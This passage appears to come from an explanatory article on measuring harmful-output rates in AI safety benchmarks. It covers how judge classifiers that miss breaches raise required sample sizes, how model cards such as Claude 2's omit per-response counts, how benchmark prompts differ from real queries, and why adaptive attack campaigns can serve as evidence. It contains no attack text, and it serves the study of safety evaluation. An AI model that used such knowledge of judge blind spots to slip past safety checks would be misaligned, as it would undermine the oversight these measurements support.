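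These results depend on a fixed scoring rule, so the harm rate here is the rate the judge would report. If the judge catches only 56% of breaches, as the *HarmBench* classifier did when Wan and colleagues tested it, ruling out a true rate of 1% takes 532 clean responses instead of 299, even if the 56% is exact. A judge with frequent false alarms will rarely produce a clean result, so people have to check its flags first.

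The prompts also have to be roughly independent, and published figures often omit the information readers need to account for clusters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. Each prompt had five sampled responses, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

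Even a very low bound applies only to requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary user queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends evidence other than larger benchmarks, such as a skilled attack campaign that adapts to the model's answers. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those success rates are illustrative. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and developers who have such models almost never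 publish the result.
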